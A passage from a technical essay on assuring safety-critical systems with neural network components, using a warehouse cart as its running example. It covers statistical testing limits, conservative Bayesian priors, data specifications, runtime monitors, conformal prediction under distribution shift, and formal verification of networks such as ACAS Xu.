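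The record of past retraining adds little evidence that the next version will be good. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if an observer starts out not knowing how often a process succeeds and then sees $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the probability that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After the operator's twelve good versions, the chance that the next is bad is still one in fourteen. Even this estimate assumes that each retraining resembles the ones before it.

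Testing parts separately also doesn't establish how well the whole system works. Suppose the camera network and the laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000 in tests. Together they miss one person in a million if their misses are independent, but one in 1,000 if they both miss the same people, such as those lying on the floor. Testers would need about 3 million encounters with the complete pair to establish the one-in-a-million figure. A similar problem arises when one part feeds another. A route planner that passed its tests with correct positions may do badly when it gets positions from the camera network.

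Engineers can join proofs more easily, by checking that what one part guarantees is what the next part assumes, but design still matters. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that accurate reliability analysis is tractable only if few components interact and designers have a simple way to model how their failures affect each other. A network that influences everything the cart does makes this analysis harder.

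Simulation could shorten testing, because computers can run thousands of virtual carts at once. But Sifakis and Harel reject the common argument that a low enough risk per simulated mile nearly guarantees safety, since some simulated miles are more informative than others and someone has to explain how they relate to real ones. They want a simulator to look realistic and to describe each situation precisely, so that a program can check whether a rule was broken. Developers often build simulators on game platforms, which provide realism but weren't designed to produce such descriptions.

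In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that fast computers have made very long tests feasible. They add that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and whatever decides that an answer is correct. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator makes crouching people too easy to recognise, three billion simulated hours without a failure can't justify more than 99 percent confidence about crouching people, and running three trillion wouldn't raise that limit. Only comparing simulated images with real ones would reduce that doubt.

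### What conventional tests had behind them

Someone who wants to use learned components can fairly answer that nobody ever demonstrated $10^{-9}$ by testing conventional software either. Littlewood and Strigini paraphrase DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, as saying that a very low failure probability is required but that, since nobody can prove it in practice, certification will use some other, insufficient method. They admit that some people called this paraphrase a caricature. Regulators accepted flight software after extensive testing, review and paperwork, and aeroplanes became very safe. On this view, it is unfair to reject a network because its tests fall short of a standard that no other software has met.

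Conventional software also relied on tests, but engineers could read the software they were testing. Reviewers could check the design against the requirements, and coverage measurements showed which code the tests had missed. When a program passed, engineers had reasons to expect that it would also pass on similar inputs. A network can pass the same number of tests without giving them those reasons, because it has no design they can read. It is hard to say how much the readable design added to the evidence from tests.

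Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. They were astonished that users of IEC 61508, the general standard behind the SIL scale, still could not agree on what following its practices shows about the dependability achieved. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing to validate software at SIL 4, while recognising that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. Unless someone has measured the value of a readable design, engineers cannot calculate how much extra testing would make up for its absence. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, reports that carmakers certify their own cars' autonomy features and that some treat an extremely large number of passed tests as sufficient evidence.

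### Adding prior evidence

Testers who start from ignorance ignore whatever else they know about a system. Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge by combining a prior belief about the failure rate with the test results. But the prior can easily determine the conclusion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand, so the engineer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

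It is also hard to state a prior belief honestly. An expert may be willing to give a program a 90 percent chance of being free of faults, but not to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only the beliefs they can defend. An analyst then considers every complete prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

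Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposes an experiment to test a theory of roughly how certification already works. In this theory, assessors gain confidence that software is fault-free because its developers followed a standard, and that confidence supports a conservative prediction of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that good practice is evidence for a "probability of perfection", not for any particular failure rate above zero.

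Let $\theta$ be the probability that the program has no faults, and let $x$ be the probability that a faulty version would survive $t$ hours. After $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ is

$$R = \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)x^2}{\theta + (1-\theta)x}.$$

The analyst doesn't know $x$ and so uses the value that makes $R$ smallest. With $\theta = 0.9$, the smallest $R$ is 0.974, compared with 0.5 for an observer who starts from ignorance. For ten further periods of $t$ hours, the analyst's figure is 0.927 and the observer's is 0.09. However long the program runs, the analyst's probability of no failure never falls below 0.9.

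Even at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of a failure during its life. Well-founded 90 percent confidence that the software has no faults gives about the same assurance, without hundreds of thousands of years of testing. Tests still help, because a program that passes them is unlikely to fail soon after entering service, even if it has faults.

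A camera network gains much less. Everyone expects it to make some mistakes, so the expert cannot sensibly claim that it has no faults and has to state something weaker, such as 90 percent confidence that it misses at most one person in 100,000. If it then completes 30,000 separate encounters without a miss, the probability that it misses the next person is about 1.1 in 100,000 in the worst case consistent with the expert's statement. An observer who started from ignorance would put it at 3.3 in 100,000. The prior belief cuts the estimate to a third, but this reduction is only as reliable as the 90 percent figure, which the expert probably based on earlier versions of the network.

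*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that reliance on expert judgment seems inevitable, because much of the uncertainty in claims about software dependability comes from limited knowledge. The paper's conservative method keeps an analyst from inventing details that the expert never stated, but it can't correct an overconfident statement. It can also be too cautious. Zhao's thesis, *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, found that some of its results were very conservative. It proposes ways to make them less so, but suggests that in other cases such results could warn regulators about claims based on looser reasoning.

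### Testing the whole system

Sifakis and Harel argue that simulation and testing are the only realistic way to validate a complete autonomous system, whether engineers wrote its parts or trained them. A proof would need a model of the system's surroundings, and nobody can write a complete one because the number and behaviour of nearby vehicles and people keep changing. They therefore propose better tests, in which a scenario generator steers the simulated system toward risky situations and a monitor checks each run against formal rules, such as traffic law written in logical notation. If engineers can show that two scenarios are equivalent for the rule being tested, they need to run only one.

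Sifakis's 2026 paper is more pessimistic. It argues that tests can refute the behavioural properties of neural networks but never prove them, and it predicts that AI systems will not reach the level of assurance of traditional critical systems. Sifakis considers failure rates on the order of $10^{-8}$ per hour currently impossible with AI components. The only way he suggests to compensate is to give systems explicit knowledge that engineers can inspect, which he calls a potential avenue.

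This claim seems too strong for individual networks, because researchers can prove some limited properties of them. It is more convincing for whole systems, because the model still differs from the real street even if every part has a proof. But engineers can still choose how much they need to establish by testing. Sifakis and Harel themselves discuss run-time assurance, where the trusted parts need validated models but the untrusted system does not.

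For the cart, suppose that a guard misses one unsafe proposal in 100,000, whatever the network does. To reach $10^{-9}$ per hour, the network may then make one unsafe proposal in 10,000 hours. Testers can support that claim with about 30,000 hours without an unsafe proposal, which the fleet accumulates in five or six weeks. To support the guard's miss rate, they can generate unsafe proposals automatically. About 300,000 caught in a row would be enough, if they resemble the ones the network would make. With monthly retraining, though, each version of the network is replaced before the fleet can accumulate the hours needed to test it.

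## Stating what a learned component must do and when it can be relied on

Testers can count the people a camera network misses only after someone has decided what counts as a person and which people the network has to detect. Engineers can specify the warehouse cart's stopping-distance program in one line: at 2 metres per second, brake once the nearest object is within 1.4 metres plus a margin. Nobody has managed to write such a line for the network, so its designers have to state its task in some other way. They also need a way to tell when to rely less on its outputs.

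### A pedestrian in pixels

A computer stores a one-megapixel colour photograph as a list of three million numbers, and a complete specification of a pedestrian detector would give the right answer for every such list. "Detect every pedestrian" is not a complete specification because it doesn't define "pedestrian" in terms of those numbers. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", and suggests writing "person" instead to match the intent better. This change includes wheelchair users but still doesn't specify which pixel values represent a person.

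Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to define "pedestrian" in formal logic. Under this definition, an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. The definition leaves out people who are sitting in a wheelchair, have lost an arm or have their head hidden from view. A program also can't apply it without definitions of "leg" and "torso" in terms of pixels, which are just as hard to write. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

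Engineers can still write partial specifications. For example, Salay and Czarnecki give the conditions that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall and that shifting an image one pixel to the right must not change the network's answer. Each condition covers an unlimited number of images, so engineers can use it to check training data, test the network, sometimes prove properties of it, and catch impossible outputs in operation.

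Other partial specifications constrain how outputs may change over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) cites the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where sensors on an Uber vehicle detected a pedestrian but the perception system never settled on a single class for the pedestrian. A rule that a tracked object must keep its class would have flagged this without needing a definition of a pedestrian. But the rule cannot catch consistent errors, such as a network classifying a crouching worker as a pallet in every frame.

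Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of the software methods in ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, still apply when a component has no specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. About half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply, but only if engineers can read the implementation, which they can't do for a neural network.

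### Data in place of a specification

Engineers therefore fall back on the training examples as the specification. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, quote the slogan "data is the new specification". Salay and Czarnecki disagree, arguing that a specification is valuable because it covers every case of some kind, whereas a training set covers only its own examples and may not represent the other cases. They are right about an arbitrary collection of images, but the National Academies' proposal is more demanding, because designers would have to write requirements for the data and then collect data to meet them.

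The designers begin with a scenario catalogue, which divides the operating domain into an exhaustive set of situations. For a car, one scenario might be a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with the weather and any parked vehicles specified. For each scenario they set an accuracy target and list the dimensions along which the data must vary. Part of a catalogue for the cart might look like this, with invented numbers:

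| Scenario | Share of encounters | Highest acceptable miss rate | Dimensions of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking upright in an open aisle | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | Distance, direction, clothing, lighting |
| Person stepping out from behind a rack | 4% | 1 in 10,000 | Visible part of the body, speed, distance |
| Person crouching or lying on the floor | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | Posture, orientation, clothing, nearby objects |

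Separate targets matter because training normally minimises the average error. Suppose the network misses one person in 10,000 in the first two scenarios and one in 20 in the third. Its overall miss rate is about 6 in 10,000, which would satisfy an overall target of 1 in 1,000, yet it misses 500 times too many people on the floor. The overall rate also depends on how the cart is used. Bensalem and colleagues define the error of a network $N$ as

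$$G = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[N(x) \neq f(x)] \, O(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the right answer for input $x$ and $O(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in operation. If stocktaking raises the share of crouching people from 1 to 3 percent, $G$ rises to about 16 in 10,000 and breaks the overall target, although nobody has touched the network.

To estimate how much data they need to reach a target, designers collect a small set and plot a learning curve, which shows accuracy against the amount of training data. Suppose the error on crouching people halves whenever the data quadruple. If 1,000 images give an error of 4 percent, 64,000 should give 0.5 percent, but the table's target of 0.01 percent would take 160 million. At that point it is probably cheaper to rely on the laser scanner for people on the floor. The National Academies describe choosing a target as a trade-off between the cost of data and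 the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out data requirements for a network that triggers a car's emergency brake for pedestrians. These requirements must ensure that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and a matrix traces them to the component's safety requirements. For example, every image must show a road from a vehicle's perspective, and any image with pedestrians must contain exactly one. A reviewer can check the data against both requirements and see that such data provide no direct evidence of how the network handles two people crossing together.

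Practice seems less orderly. In interviews for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), engineers said that some clients had given them clear, precise requirements that turned out to be impossible to meet with the available data. One said that annotation specifications have to be worked out with suppliers by trial and error. The National Academies want better tools for this, and also suggest a check that doesn't need them. A separate verification team writes its own data requirements, and if the two teams' lists largely agree, that suggests the requirements are valid.

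### The images between the examples

No data set contains every image, so designers have to assume how the network will behave on images outside it. The National Academies describe this assumption as a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get an answer between theirs. If the network detects a worker at 4 metres and at 6, it should detect the same worker at 5. The assumption is plausible for distance, but when each image consists of three million numbers, it is often unclear which images lie between which others.

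Suppose the network that treated snow as evidence of a bear was trained on 500 photographs of bears, all on snow, and 500 of dogs, all on grass. The rules "bear-shaped means bear" and "snow means bear" both get all 1,000 right. Nothing in the data favours the first rule, and the second is probably easier to learn because the background fills most of each picture. If testers hold back 200 of the photographs, the snow rule gets those right too. But most of the pixels in a photograph of a bear on grass resemble those in the dog photographs, so smoothness applied to pixels gives the answer "dog". The network fits its data, passes its test and satisfies the smoothness assumption, but it still fails to identify the animal, which is what its designers cared about.

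This is shortcut learning. It is one form of what *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) calls a semantic gap, a discrepancy between the intended function and the specified one. Testers can look for shortcuts by pasting the animals onto other backgrounds, or by using explanation methods that show which parts of an image the answer depends on. Designers can add photographs of bears on grass and dogs on snow to the training data. The National Academies find that better methods are needed for all of this, and current explanation methods are labour-intensive.

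Designers will only think to swap backgrounds if they have recognized the background as something that can vary. If everyone in the cart's training images wears a high-visibility vest, a designer who listed clothing as a dimension of variation will notice that other clothing is missing. But if the model learns a shortcut along a dimension that nobody listed, neither training nor testing will catch it.

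### Leaving the domain, and meeting something new inside it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines a learned part's operating domain as the conditions under which engineers specifically designed it to function as intended, including limits on environment, place and time of day (quoted in Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*). The cart's domain might be one building with a dry, level floor and the lights on.

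A domain detector must detect when the system leaves its operating domain, for example because the lights fail. Engineers can often build the detector from simple rules and separate sensors, such as a light meter, and verify it by conventional methods. Where only a camera can recognise the boundary, the National Academies recommend collecting examples that cover every way the system could leave the domain, then training a classifier to distinguish conditions inside the domain from those outside it.

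When the cart meets a visitor on a mobility scooter, it is still in its building with the lights on, but nothing in the training data looked like this. A novelty detector should raise an alarm. It usually works by comparing the network's internal representation of the object with those of familiar objects. But a network learns only the features its training task requires. Suppose height relative to width was enough to tell people from pallets in training, and the network learned little else. A worker lying on the floor is low and wide, so the network represents the worker as an ordinary pallet. The novelty detector raises no alarm, because the representation it checks has already lost the difference between a person and a pallet.

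Testers can estimate a domain detector's error rate by collecting data on both sides of a boundary that engineers have written down. The data must be representative, and the National Academies think independent teams can make that more likely. A novelty detector has no such boundary. Testers can hide some known kinds of object from training and count how many of those objects the detector flags, although engineers would usually rather train on any novelty they can collect in advance. Testers can also vary the number of hidden kinds to extrapolate a trend. The result applies to future novelties only if they resemble the hidden ones, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

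Dario and colleagues tested three monitors around a small network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a permitted landing cone. The appearance monitor measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected images whose values were extreme compared with those of the training images. The third, which they call an out-of-model-scope monitor, compared the network's internal values with those from correct detections. By a strict standard of accuracy, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways it had not seen in training.

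| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

All the percentages are shares of the whole test set. Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41 percent of the errors. Among the images the monitors accepted, the network was still wrong on 17.7 percent. The appearance monitor alone rejected 19 percent of images and caught 20 percent of errors, so on this test it was hardly better than chance, while the model-scope monitor did about twice as well as chance. The domain monitor, however, is meant to reject images from outside the landing cone even if the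 network gets them right. Dario and colleagues judge the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

The appearance monitor did better on deliberately degraded images. With medium defocus blur, it rejected every image, including the 42 percent that the network got wrong. With medium frosted blur, the network got 39 percent of images wrong and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors, presumably because this blur changes the four measured properties much less. A detector of this kind responds to changes in the properties its designers chose to measure.

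### Calibrated probabilities

Most networks also produce a number that looks like a confidence. A network might assign a probability of 0.8 that a shape in the aisle is a person, but training doesn't guarantee that 80 percent of such shapes are people. A component is calibrated if, in actual use, the answers to which it assigns probability $p$ are right with frequency $p$. The National Academies conclude that learned components need to provide calibrated uncertainty, because the rest of the system has to decide how cautious to be.

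Simple adjustments often help. In temperature scaling, engineers divide the network's raw scores by a number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the raw score for label $y$. A $T$ above 1 makes the network less confident without changing its best guess. Engineers fit only one number, so they need few labelled cases, but those cases have to resemble the ones the system will meet. The National Academies found no general method for more complicated outputs, such as the future paths of everyone nearby.

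Calibration also does not ensure that confidence scores help identify errors. A network that is right on 97 percent of images and reports 0.97 for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same whether it is right or wrong.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a network's single best guess with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the network works or how accurate it is. In the most common version, engineers choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and proceed as follows.

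1. Set aside $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score that is high when the network did badly on it, for instance $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, where $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the probability the network gave to the true label.
3. Sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest, with $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Call it $q$.
4. For a new input $x$, output every label whose score would be at most $q$:

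$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - p_y(x) \le q \,\}.$$

The guarantee is

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X$ is the new input and $Y$ its true label.

With 999 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.01$, $k$ is $1000 \times 0.99 = 990$, so $q$ is the 990th smallest score. If $q$ is 0.93, the set contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.07. Suppose the network sees a crouching worker and gives probabilities of 0.80 to "pallet", 0.15 to "person" and 0.05 to "doorway". Its best guess is wrong, but the set contains both "pallet" and "person", so the cart can slow down.

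*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which applies the method to warnings for test pilots, gives the core result of the proof. If the new case's score and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 scores is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 99 percent probability of being among the lowest 990. Ties can only raise this probability.

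Calibration can be relied on only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable. They are if the cart's operator calibrates on a random half of last month's encounters and tests on the other half, but not if the calibration cases come from summer and the new ones from a dark afternoon in December. Successive images from one journey also aren't exchangeable with images from other journeys, because successive images resemble each other.

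Nor can the method get anywhere near the aviation target. Step 3 needs $k \le n$, because with $n$ scores there is no $(n+1)$-th smallest. That requires

$$(n+1)(1-\alpha) \le n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

Conformal prediction is a good way to use test data, but for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ it needs at least 999,999,999 labelled cases. With fewer, the only set that keeps the guarantee is the one containing every label, which gives the cart no useful information. The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With exactly 999,999,999 cases, there is a 37 percent chance that the threshold they actually got misses more than one case in a billion. Reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3 billion cases, the same number as for failure-free testing.

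The guarantee is also an average over inputs. Suppose the cart meets 1,000 people, of whom 980 are upright and 20 are crouching. A 1 percent miss rate allows ten misses, and all ten could be crouching people. The 99 percent guarantee would still hold even though the system missed half of the crouching people. Calibrating separately on crouching people fixes this but requires at least 99 labelled cases of them. A guarantee for each individual image would require further assumptions.

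A set of labels doesn't help when the network fails to detect a person at all, so researchers have adapted conformal prediction to detection. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, some of them from Airbus, apply it to the position of the box a network draws around a runway. They see a path to certification. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) is more cautious and warns that, on the road, changes in weather, lighting or sensors may break the assumption the method relies on.

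### When conditions change after calibration

Recent experiments suggest that this warning matters a lot. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026), which is still in progress, sets the confidence threshold of an existing object detector by conformal risk control, a variant that bounds the average share of objects missed. The detector was allowed to miss 20 percent of objects, a lenient limit for a system that has to avoid people. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28 to 36 percent at night. Recalibrating on night images brought the misses back within the limit, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for a cart to be usable if it braked for each one. Using separate thresholds also requires the system to identify the current conditions, and the camera-only weather estimators tested could not isolate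 fog.

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (2026) shows that average coverage can hide much lower coverage for some kinds of object. Sharma and Dutta calibrated three image classifiers on 25,000 ImageNet photographs so that the set of labels each one gave for an image would contain the right label 90 percent of the time. They then tested the classifiers on sketches of the same thousand kinds of object. The sets contained the right label about 86 percent of the time overall, but for 10 to 12 percent of the kinds, coverage was below 70 percent, and for the worst kind it was zero. With 50 sketches per kind, chance alone would put almost no kinds below 70 percent.

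Raising the coverage target didn't solve the problem for the worst kinds. At a target of 99.9 percent, one classifier's worst kind reached only 31 percent coverage, with sets that contained 453 of the 1,000 labels on average. Performance on photographs was a poor predictor of which kinds would fail on sketches. Only calibration with labelled sketches of every kind helped much, raising the worst to 75 percent, but it requires engineers to have already collected data in the new conditions.

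A general alarm for distribution shift can detect a change without showing how serious its effects are. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight prediction tasks from a company supply chain, using models calibrated at the onset of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested on later data. With the same 90 percent coverage target and the same shift in time, coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard shift detectors raised an alarm on all eight, but their readings had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage. Lee found a better predictor, the share of a model's decisions that depends on its single most important input, though it worked for one family of decision-tree models and poorly for neural networks. The tasks used tables of business records, so the numbers won't carry over to camera images, but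 there too, detecting a shift is probably not enough to know its consequences.

Some methods keep a guarantee under distribution shift by making assumptions about the shift. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble those in deployment. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) derive lower bounds on coverage when the shift is limited in size. In their experiments, their method loses less coverage but produces larger prediction sets. A safety argument can use such a bound if someone can justify the assumed limit on the shift.

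The system can cause the shift itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a controller that updates its safety margins may change the data the guarantee depends on. If the cart slows down whenever its predictions are uncertain, workers may learn to walk in front of it, and the calibration cases would then no longer represent how people behave around it.

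### Acting on a doubtful signal

The National Academies recommend that a system hedge when it is uncertain. A car that can't identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer for a better view, turn up its headlights at night, and leave plenty of room if the object looks like it could move. None of this needs a guarantee of $10^{-9}$, as long as the uncertainty signal can only make the system more cautious.

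Suppose a verified guard already keeps the cart safe at up to 2 metres per second, and a high uncertainty reading reduces the speed to 0.5. If the reading is wrongly low, the cart is as safe as the guard makes it. Now suppose the designers let the cart go at 3 metres per second whenever uncertainty is low. The safety argument then relies on the reading, which has become a trusted component with no adequate guarantee. The same thing happens less visibly if the designers relax the guard because the novelty detector seems to work well. (A guard that gets its own picture of the world from a learned component raises further problems.)

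A cautious response can also be dangerous. A warehouse cart can stop anywhere, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a strange shadow may be hit from behind. The car's designers have to treat false alarms as a hazard too and set a limit on them. Operators will also switch off a monitor that rejects a third of good images, so a fair test of any such monitor is whether it catches more errors than rejecting the same number of inputs at random.

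A designer can quantify the signal's reliability when the target error rate is modest. A thousand freshly labelled encounters per scenario are enough to calibrate a 1 percent miss rate, and the cart's operator could feasibly repeat the calibration after every monthly retraining. The resulting figure is valid for that version and that mix of people, and the designer can use it in the safety argument as the error rate of one part among several.

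After the cart has stopped, the operator can also use the alarms to decide what the next retraining should cover. The operator can label the flagged images, add a new scenario to the catalogue and collect data for it. These labels show how many alarms were false. To estimate how many novelties the detector missed, the operator also has to label a random sample of the images that raised no alarm.

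## Proving properties of a neural network

Calibration and conformal prediction describe how often a network is wrong on average over a population of inputs. For some properties, engineers can get a stronger result, a proof that a trained network never violates them on any input in a stated set. Given a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of safe outputs $Y$, they have to show that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X.$$

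Suppose a small network sets the warehouse cart's speed from a few measurements. $X$ might contain every situation with an object less than 1.4 metres ahead, and $Y$ only the command to stop. A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a property. It either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$) or runs out of time. A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of a false property. Verification does not require understanding what the network's parameters mean, because the network is a formula in which every number is known.

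### Why exact verification is hard

Each unit in a typical network computes a weighted sum $z$ of numbers from the layer before, then applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0, z)$. An active ReLU has a positive sum and passes it on unchanged, while an inactive one outputs 0. If the set of active ReLUs were fixed, the network would reduce to one linear formula, and standard methods could quickly find its largest and smallest values. But which ReLUs are active depends on the input, so each ReLU splits the problem into two cases. A network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

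Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. One half of the proof is easy, because anyone who has a counterexample can confirm it by running the network once. For the other half, they turned logic puzzles into networks. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, the statement "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" becomes

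$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (a + b + c)),$$

which equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The sum of $n$ such expressions reaches $n$ only if all $n$ statements are true together. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether a network's output can reach $n$ would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and computer scientists have looked for a way to do that for decades. This result concerns the worst case, and many networks are much easier.

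### Bounds first, then cases

A network with two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The requirement is $y \le 1.5$. It holds, because the largest possible value of $y$ is 1, but the verifier doesn't know that yet.

The approach that takes the least computation is to push intervals through the network layer by layer. Since $x_1 - x_2$ lies between $-1$ and 1, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1, and so does $h_2$. This gives $y \le 2$, which is true but doesn't prove the requirement. The bound is loose because the method treats $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x_2 = 0$ and $h_2$ reaches 1 only when $x_2 = 1$.

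The verifier can recover it by splitting the problem according to which ReLUs are active.

| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | $0$ | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 1 |
| Inactive | Active | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 1 |
| Active | Active | $2x_1 - 1$ | 1 |

That proves the requirement, but listing every case is infeasible with 300 ReLUs. Branch-and-bound splits only where the bounds are too loose. Here, if $h_1$ is inactive, the interval for $h_2$ already gives $y \le 1$, so the verifier needs to split $h_2$ only when $h_1$ is active. It can also split the inputs. Halving the range of $x_1$, and then halving the range of $x_2$ within the upper half of the $x_1$ range, gives three boxes in which intervals alone show that $y$ is at most 1, 1.5 and 1.5, respectively.

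Better bounds save splits. In linear bound propagation, the verifier bounds each ReLU by a straight line instead of a constant. If the sum $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, $l = -1$ and $u = 1$ for both ReLUs, so $h_1 \le (x_1 - x_2 + 1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (x_1 + x_2)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x_2$ and gives $y \le x_1 + 0.5 \le 1.5$, which proves the requirement without splitting. Proving a stricter requirement, such as $y \le 1.2$, would still require splitting.

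### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tried their verifier, Reluplex, on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern for certified avionics with little memory. Its developers had explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It then scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could have missed a bad advisory between the simulated points.

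Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets the input and output of a ReLU disagree for a while, repairs the disagreement, and splits on that ReLU only after several repairs. In many runs, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest. These are five of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked:

| Property | Networks | Result |
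|---|---|---|
| Intruder straight ahead, approaching, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all, in about 8 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, in about 110 hours; 4 timed out |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; false for 35 |
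| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample, after about 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row revealed a real difference between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this difference, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the third row led to no repair, because the engineers decided on reflection that the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory was acceptable. The property itself was wrong, which only people who knew how the system should behave could have noticed.

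### The 2026 competition

Research teams have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. On ACAS Xu, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of just under two minutes per combination. One of these combinations includes the strong-turn property on which Reluplex timed out.

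The winner, $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. However, almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, and its results on some other benchmarks were more mixed.

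| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-grid dispatch | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted solution breaks grid limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
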